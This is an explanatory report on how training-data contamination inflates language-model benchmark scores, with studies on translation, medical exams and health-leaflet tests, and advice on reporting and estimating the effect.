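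Agencies usually publish a document and its translation on separate pages. In the study's closest condition, the researchers added the source and the reference as separate texts at different points in training. This inflated scores more than adding the reference alone, but less than adding full pairs. This result is the most relevant to official translations, although the researchers tested the condition only with a single copy late in training.

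Inflation was larger for translation out of English, the direction most health agencies need, than into English. The researchers kept Wolof, Yoruba and Acehnese out of the training data apart from the test sentences, and even 100 copies of those sentences produced no inflation in these languages. A current model trained on plenty of Yoruba text might behave differently. Each experiment ran only once, with one ordering of the data, so the averages are more reliable than the figures for any one language.

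### Contamination across languages

Many agencies publish the same leaflet in ten or twenty languages. FLORES-200, a translation test, similarly has the same sentences in some 200 languages. Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used it in *When Flores Bloomz Wrong* to test whether a model trained on some language pairs gets inflated scores on others.

One study fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on English FLORES sentences paired with their equivalents in each of ten other languages, until the model had heavily memorised them. It then tested the model on language pairs it had not been trained on, such as Tamil to French. BLEU rose for most of these pairs, by up to 16 points. But scores on COMET, a measure of whether a translation keeps the meaning, fell for every pair except those into Māori and Xhosa. Anyone relying on BLEU alone would have concluded that the model had improved at translation, when it had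 mostly become worse.

Tan and colleagues attribute the gains to memorised text in the target language. If a model has memorised the Urdu version of a norovirus leaflet, its score for translating the Polish version into Urdu may be inflated, even if nobody published the two together. The fine-tuning was deliberately extreme, so the 16 points are not an estimate of the inflation for a leaflet that a model processed a few times.

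Rewording the source text does not reliably remove the inflation. Bloomz, an older model whose training data included FLORES, still scored 62 BLEU when translating paraphrased Vietnamese into Tamil. Replacing all the names cut its scores by 10 to 20 points, but Llama, which had no known exposure to FLORES, also lost about 10 because the reference translations still contained the old names. Only the difference between the two models' losses points to memorisation. Replacing names would also change little in a norovirus leaflet, which contains hardly any.

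Estimates of how many models have seen FLORES differ widely. According to *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (2026), earlier text-matching methods flagged all seven models examined, while a statistical test called STAMP flagged only 1.2% of model-language combinations. Neither figure is the share of exposed sentences, so neither can be used as c.

Training on translated questions can also inflate scores in the original language, as Yao and colleagues found with Spanish. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, trained four models on Arabic translations of questions from MMLU, the multi-subject exam, and tested them on the English originals. All four improved. Mistral 7B rose from 57.7% to 69.0% when the training data included every translated question, but only to 58.0% when it included a tenth of them.

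The contaminated models also trained on more data in total, which may explain some of these gains. Gemma, for example, rose from 22.0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, to 28.4%. It may mainly have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions.

The same researchers ran an open-book version with XQuAD, in which the model answers from a passage. Scores rose overall for three models, but Mistral's fell from 0.302 to 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results don't give a dependable estimate of how much scores are inflated in open-book tests on leaflets. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of having seen the passages, because the training data included the translated questions and answers as well.

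### Related text and reworded questions

Palavalli and colleagues often found similar gains from training on test material and on related material, but their figures show how much this depends on the task. In SQuAD, a model reads a Wikipedia passage and answers a question about it. In the Children's Book Test, it fills in a missing word from a story.

| Extra training | SQuAD, exact answers | Children's Book Test, exact answers | Chat summaries (ROUGE-L) |
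|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8% | 19.4% | 25.8 |
| Related items from the same dataset | 52.4% | 44.2% | 26.4 |
| The test items themselves | 53.4% | 52.1% | 27.0 |

On SQuAD, related items raised the score about nine-tenths as much as the test items did. On the Children's Book Test they raised it about three-quarters as much, so the test items had a clear advantage. On the chat summaries they raised it about half as much, but the test items added only 1.2 points there.

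The model was GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. Before fine-tuning, it could barely do these tasks, scoring about 1% on both question tests, so any example of the right kind could help it a lot. A current chatbot can already answer questions about a passage, so the same related material would probably help it much less.

Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the texts in its corpus most similar to MuSR questions, but not equivalent to them, and its score barely changed. This conflicts with the GPT-2 result less than it appears to, because the related items in the GPT-2 experiments were other questions from the same dataset, not just text on the same topic. Olmo 3 also improved when it trained on other questions from the same test.

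Olmo 3's scores on MuSR rose by 10 to 11 points when Spiesberger and colleagues mixed reworded test questions into its training data at about the rate they estimated for real corpora, 4 in every 10,000 items. They measured this rise on questions that had no reworded version in the data. The training examples included worked reasoning from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which may account for some of the gain.

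*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports almost the opposite for much smaller models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters. The researchers added copies of a maths test to the training data. Up to 10 copies made little difference to scores, while about 100 raised them close to the maximum. The gain disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems, because models this small could not do the maths at all and relied entirely on the memorised wording.

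Neither study settles the question for health leaflets. A second leaflet on norovirus usually contains the answer to a question about the first, whereas a text on the same topic as a reasoning puzzle doesn't help anyone solve it. On closed-book factual questions, related text can therefore help as much as the original document, regardless of its effect on puzzles or code.

### MedThink-Bench

*Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports how scores on one medical test, MedThink-Bench, changed after questions suspected of contamination were removed. The test has 500 difficult questions from ten public datasets. Medical experts wrote out the reasoning steps that lead to the answer for each question. A model gets one score for correct answers and another for the share of the experts' steps that appear in its explanation.

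To estimate contamination, the researchers had each model answer every question once without randomness and 50 times with some. They flagged a question if more than 1% of the 50 answers (so at least one) were almost identical to the one given without randomness, meaning that the edit distance was within 5% of the length. They flagged 25.2% of questions for MedGemma-27B and 11.8% for Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o.

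These ratios estimate c, not inflation. MedGemma answered 38.4% of all questions correctly. The simple estimate of its inflation would be about 21 points if it got every flagged question right, and zero if it did equally well on the flagged questions and the others.

Zhou and colleagues then retested the models on 200 questions they judged clean. Answer accuracy fell noticeably for a few models, including MedGemma and Llama-3.3-70B, while reasoning scores stayed about the same for every model.

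The fall in accuracy is consistent with contamination, but the method could also produce it in a model that had not seen the questions in training. A model tends to repeat an answer to which it gives a high probability, so the flagged questions may be the ones that were easy for it and the remaining 200 the harder ones. Most models' scores did not drop noticeably, which counts against this explanation if they all answered the same 200 questions. Scoring MedGemma on a random 200 of the 500 questions could also move its score by about 5 points either way by chance.

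The reasoning scores probably stayed stable because the experts wrote the reasoning steps specially for this test. A crawler could have collected the questions and answers from the older datasets, but not the steps. The same approach could work for leaflets if health professionals wrote new marking criteria instead of using an agency's published summary as the reference. However, stable reasoning scores do not make up for inflated accuracy, because the two scores measure different things. MedGemma came first of 12 models for reasoning but chose the right answer less than 40% of the time.

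### When only the document was in the training data

Most of these experiments added whole test items, with the answers, to the training data. For a new test built on public leaflets, the training data usually contains the leaflets but not the test items, so gains of 20 percentage points or 30 BLEU points are poor guides to how much its scores are inflated. The few experiments that isolate the source text suggest that its effect depends on the task.

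For **translation**, the evidence is fairly direct. In the study by Kocyigit and colleagues, source-only contamination did not consistently inflate scores in models of up to 8 billion parameters. This condition corresponds to a test that pairs a public English leaflet with a newly commissioned reference translation. If the official translation is also online, the results for contamination with both source and reference apply instead.

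For **closed-book questions**, a model may learn very little from one copy of a document. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes attempts to teach a model the contents of a small set of documents and then question it without them. Further training on the documents themselves was ineffective, so the researchers generated a larger set of texts from them and trained on that. Public health advice already exists in many versions, and a model can learn the facts from those, as the Hubble models did, so any one leaflet probably adds little.

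*StudyBench* (2026), which tests whether models can learn from 11 textbooks, separates the two kinds of exposure by design. The researchers cut the test problems and their solutions out of the books before training models on them, then checked that none of the wording remained. A model can then memorise every page without having seen a test answer. This works for textbooks because the exercises are separate from the explanations, but it can't be done with a leaflet because the test answers are the leaflet's own sentences.

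No experiment covered here added only the documents to the training data and then measured the score on **open-book questions and summaries**. The results for the reversed cancer abstracts in the previous section suggest that inflation is small when the page states the answer plainly, but they don't give a figure for leaflets.

A test builder with an open-weight model could estimate the effect of source exposure by experiment. The builder would take leaflets that have never been online, train the model further on a random half of them, without any questions, and then ask open-book questions about both halves. Because the halves are random, they should be about equally difficult, so the difference in accuracy estimates the effect. With 100 leaflets in each half, one question per leaflet and accuracy around 80%, the standard error of that difference would be nearly 6 percentage points, so detecting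 an effect of a few points would take many more leaflets. Training on the leaflets last would probably produce a larger effect than a single copy seen early in training, since the translation models lost much of what they had gained early on.

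## Judging and reporting a result

Most testers cannot train a model with and without the leaflets, so published results often include an argument that contamination matters little. Two health evaluations from 2026 contain most of the usual arguments between them.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Clinical Audiology (AUDIOLOGYBENCH)* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 67 textbook cases about hearing loss. Each case had a written history and images such as audiograms, which chart the results of hearing tests. The models had to report the test results, make a diagnosis and recommend care. The books date from 2020 to 2023, before any of the models came out, so the researchers had no newer cases for comparison. They ran no completion test and acknowledge that the models may have been trained on the cases.

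In *OpenMedEval*, Bi, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested 172 open models on 326,100 multiple-choice questions, nearly all from Chinese medical examinations. They give four reasons to doubt that memorisation was the main cause of the scores, but accept that they cannot rule out contamination.

### Are comparisons between models safer?

Li and colleagues argue that their conclusions rest on differences between scores, which uniform contamination would affect much less than the scores themselves. If exposure adds the same number of points to every model's score, the gaps between models don't change.

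Exposure is rarely that even across models. The contamination check on MedThink-Bench, for example, flagged far more questions for MedGemma than for GPT-4o. Suppose model A would score 80% without exposure and model B 84%. If exposure adds 8 points to A's score and 1 point to B's, A scores 88% and B 85%, so A appears to be better by 3 points.

In another part of AudiologyBench, eight models answered 150 multiple-choice questions from online sources and 206 from textbooks. Their scores ranged from 35.0% to 72.3% on the textbook questions, but only from 95.3% to 98.7% on the online ones. GPT-4o scored lowest on the textbook questions but about as well as the others on the online ones. The online questions may have been easier, or the models may have trained on them. In either case, a tester who used only those questions would have missed most of the difference between the models.

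OpenMedEval similarly argues that the ranking of models hardly depends on the year of the exam. Across 168 models, scores on the 2017–2020 and 2021–2024 licensing exams had a correlation of 0.973. But a model trained on both sets of exams would also keep its rank. Bi and colleagues call the comparison a check on the ranking, "not a contamination test".

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically grounded evaluation of large language models for traditional Chinese medicine*, argue that leaked examination questions undermine comparisons between models as well as individual scores. They reviewed 20 studies but could not obtain complete training data for the models involved, or check whether developers had trained models on past exam papers specifically to raise their scores. A specialist model trained this way could outscore a general one without having more medical knowledge.

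Their article concerns item contamination and does not measure how often leaked questions change a ranking. Most large models have probably had similar exposure to NHS pages, so a new test built on those pages should give a more reliable ranking than one based on old examination papers. A tester can check the ranking by changing the questions slightly. The Decoder's *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds* reports that minor changes to medical questions cut some models' accuracy from 80% to 42%. A change can also make a question harder, so a drop doesn't prove memorisation, but a ranking that stays the same after such changes deserves more trust.

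### Failing where memory should have helped

The models in AudiologyBench averaged 89.7 out of 100 for recommending care but 67.9 for reporting the test results, where they made a critical error in 35.4% of answers. Li and colleagues argue that memorisation would have produced the opposite pattern, because a model that had memorised a textbook case would have reported the test results correctly.

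This is good evidence that the models were not reproducing full written accounts of most cases, but memory may still have affected the recommendations. A model may retain the fact that patients like this need a hearing aid and a referral without retaining the exact figures in the case. General clinical knowledge would produce the same pattern, so the scores cannot distinguish it from memory of the cases.

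The researchers also compared the models with two audiologists on 16 of the cases. When reporting test results, the audiologists made critical errors in 3.1% of answers and the models in 81.2%. The researchers rightly point out that memorisation cannot explain a failure that humans avoid, but the concern about contamination is that memorisation explains the models' successes. They had also deliberately chosen many cases that the models had failed, which left out many of those where memorisation might have helped.

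The same objection applies to their point that all four models failed to report the results properly in the same 11 cases, when chance alone would produce about one such case. This overlap suggests that some audiograms are hard for models to read, but it is not evidence about the cases the models got right.

A more direct test would be to remove the images and ask for the results anyway. If a model gives the correct hearing thresholds when they are not in the written history, it has almost certainly memorised the case.

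### Better scores on harder and newer examinations

In OpenMedEval, models often did better on the Chief Physician exams, the highest of four professional levels, than on the entry-level licensing exam. Bi and colleagues see this as evidence against memorisation as the main cause, because advanced exams are less likely to be in training data.

Their dataset casts doubt on that. It contains 79,896 Chief Physician questions and only 4,296 from the entry-level examination, so the advanced questions were not scarce. They also say the examinations have not been systematically released online, but elsewhere in the paper they describe their sources as "publicly released practice materials" and public-domain archives. An examination for senior doctors may also be no harder for a model, since a specialist question can require only recall.

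The models also did better on newer licensing examinations, averaging 46.9% on those from 2021–2024 and 39.6% on those from 2017–2020. Of the 168 models, 157 followed this pattern. If memorisation were the main cause, one might expect higher scores on the older examinations, which have had longer to circulate, but the researchers acknowledge that the newer ones may simply have been easier. Some of the models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, came out in 2025, after all eight examinations, and could have been trained on any of them. A split by date is more informative when some questions are newer than the training cut-off.

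### Better scores from reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, scored 20 to 40 points higher in OpenMedEval than general-purpose models of similar or larger size. If the scores came only from memorised questions, any model trained on those questions should have benefited, reasoning or not. The gap is therefore evidence against memorisation as the only cause.

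Bi and colleagues call this argument "suggestive but not probative", because memorisation could raise every model's score while reasoning ability determines the order. Reasoning models may also have had more exposure to test material than other models, because developers often train them on worked answers, and some collections of worked medical answers overlap with public tests, as Agha and Anwar found with MedReason.

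How far a reasoning model outscores a general-purpose one also depends on the test. On the Chinese examinations, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-70B scored 81.5% and the general-purpose Llama-3.1-405B scored 52.0%. On US licensing questions, which have been public for years, Llama scored 95.0% and DeepSeek 95.5% (the paper also gives 97%). Llama's weaker Chinese could explain much of the larger gap on the Chinese examinations, and both US scores are too close to 100% to show a large gap. But if the models saw the US questions in training, that could also have hidden a real difference in reasoning.

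The argument is even weaker for health leaflets. Recalling that someone with norovirus should stay at home for 48 hours takes almost no reasoning, so a reasoning model's higher score would be weak evidence of whether it had memorised the leaflet.

### No text reproduced word for word

If a model can continue a widely copied text such as the Gettysburg Address but none of the leaflets, it probably has not memorised the leaflets strongly. It may still have been trained on them. Meditron, for example, was trained on research abstracts but hardly ever reproduced them.

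Failing a completion test does not show that a model's score is free of inflation, since the model can learn the 48-hour rule from reworded pages. The test is still worth running, because a clear success would establish that the model had seen the text. Li and colleagues leave the test for future work.

### When exposure is harmless

Training on official guidance is largely acceptable for a closed-book test with new questions, because a model is supposed to know official advice and reading official pages is a good way to learn it. *Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market* lists a principle for health applications that validation data should not be part of a model's training data. For a test of public guidance, it makes sense to apply that principle to the questions and answers but not to the guidance itself, since otherwise a model could pass only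 by knowing advice it had never been allowed to learn.

The reply relies on the model having learned the current advice. Vladika et al. and Guan et al. found models that gave outdated medical answers, so exposure to an old page can lower a score as well as raise it. The reply also doesn't apply to open-book tests, where the model has to follow the page it is given.

### What to report

Under recent reporting guidelines, researchers should address overlap with training data, though some guidelines give it more attention than others. *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* (Park, Suh and colleagues, 2025) sets out the MI-CLEAR-LLM checklist. Under this checklist, researchers who use test material from the internet should report the exact web addresses, whether the material is accessible and whether the model may have trained on it. The checklist does not require a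 memorisation test.

The 44-item checklist in *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (Mese, Akinci D’Antonoli and colleagues, 2026) covers the risk of contamination. Most of its developers work on AI in radiology, but the checklist is also meant for text-only studies.

CHART, a guideline for studies of chatbot health advice, seems to focus on matters other than training data contamination. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* summarises its main concerns as model identifiers, prompts, reference answers, saved responses and potential harm. *Safety, accuracy, empathy, reliability, and readability of large language model chatbot responses*, which followed CHART, gives a similar list of the items it reported. Neither list mentions training data, so a study that follows CHART may need to add information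 about it.

For a test built on public health documents, the report should give:

- the web address, version and download date of each document, and the date its answer first appeared online
- the date the questions were written and the date of any public release
- the exact model version, the dates of testing and the training cut-off, if known
- whether the model could search the web
- the corpora searched, the search strings, the length of match required and the number of documents found
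- the result of each memorisation test on the test documents and on controls, including refusals
- the score on items judged clean, with its margin of error and the method used to choose them
- the claims that exposure could affect, and in which direction.

A report needs to give the model's exact version as well as its name, because, as Park and colleagues note, a chatbot labelled "gpt-4o" could be running any of several versions. In *Performance and Hallucination Analysis of Large Language Models on European Anesthesiology Examinations*, Andrei, Giet and colleagues (2026) tested four chatbots through their websites on default settings, and the providers did not disclose the exact versions. The models averaged between 86% and 94% on each examination. All 437 questions came from public online repositories, so a reader needs to know whether the chatbots could look them up during the test.

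The last item on the list matters because contamination rarely affects every claim equally. AudiologyBench's finding that models often misreport test results is fairly safe, since remembering the cases would normally have helped them. Its finding that 98.1% of recommendations passed is less safe, and Li and colleagues use it to argue that models could be considered for drafting clinical reports. They would need new cases to show that the models recommend care equally well for patients who are not in a textbook.

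### One score of 90%, two conclusions

Suppose a model correctly answers 360 of 400 questions (90%), each about a different public UK leaflet. The tester wrote the questions after the model's training cut-off, never posted them and kept web search off. For 50 of the questions, the official advice changed after the cut-off. The model gets only 30 of these 50 right (60%), compared with 330 of the other 350 (94%). In 16 of its 20 mistakes on the changed advice, it gives the old answer.

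The same results mean different things depending on whether the model had the leaflets:

| Evidence | Closed-book test | Open-book test |
|---|---|---|
| 340 of the 400 leaflets are in open web corpora | The model probably learned the advice from such pages, which is not a flaw | The model may be able to answer without reading |
| The questions are new and unpublished | Item contamination is very unlikely | Item contamination is very unlikely |
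| The model reproduces a long passage from 12% of the leaflets and 2% of unseen controls | It has memorised some leaflets, so reworded questions are worth trying | It has memorised some of the pages it is supposed to read |
| It gives the old answer to 16 of the 50 questions on changed advice | Some of its knowledge is out of date | It gives the old advice with the new advice in front of it |

The 90% needs no deduction for source exposure if it is reported as a **closed-book result**. The tester can report that the model gave current UK advice on 90% of the questions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 93%. The report should also give the separate scores of 94% and 60%, because the overall score will fall as agencies revise more pages. If the advice behind another 50 questions changed and the model did equally badly on them, its overall score would drop to about 86%.

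As an open-book result, the 90% does not show that the model reads leaflets with 90% accuracy, because on the 350 unchanged questions it could have got the same answer from the page or from memory. The other 50 questions give better evidence of which source it used. If the tester has checked that the old advice appears nowhere on the new pages, the model relied on memory in 16 of those 50 cases, or 32%.

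A hospital whose leaflets differ from national guidance should therefore pay more attention to the 60% than to the 90%. The 60% comes from only 50 questions, so its confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%. The real models that read the reversed cancer abstracts did better than this invented one, nearly always following the edited text.

Without control leaflets, the tester still cannot estimate how far exposure inflated the open-book score. If the model scored 84% on 100 unseen leaflets of equal difficulty, the estimated inflation would be 6 points, with a confidence interval from about −2 to 14. The estimate could be close to zero even though the model clearly used its memory, because remembering old advice lowered its score on the changed pages. Before the hospital relies on the model, the tester should change one fact in each of several hundred more leaflets and count how often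 the model's answer matches the page.
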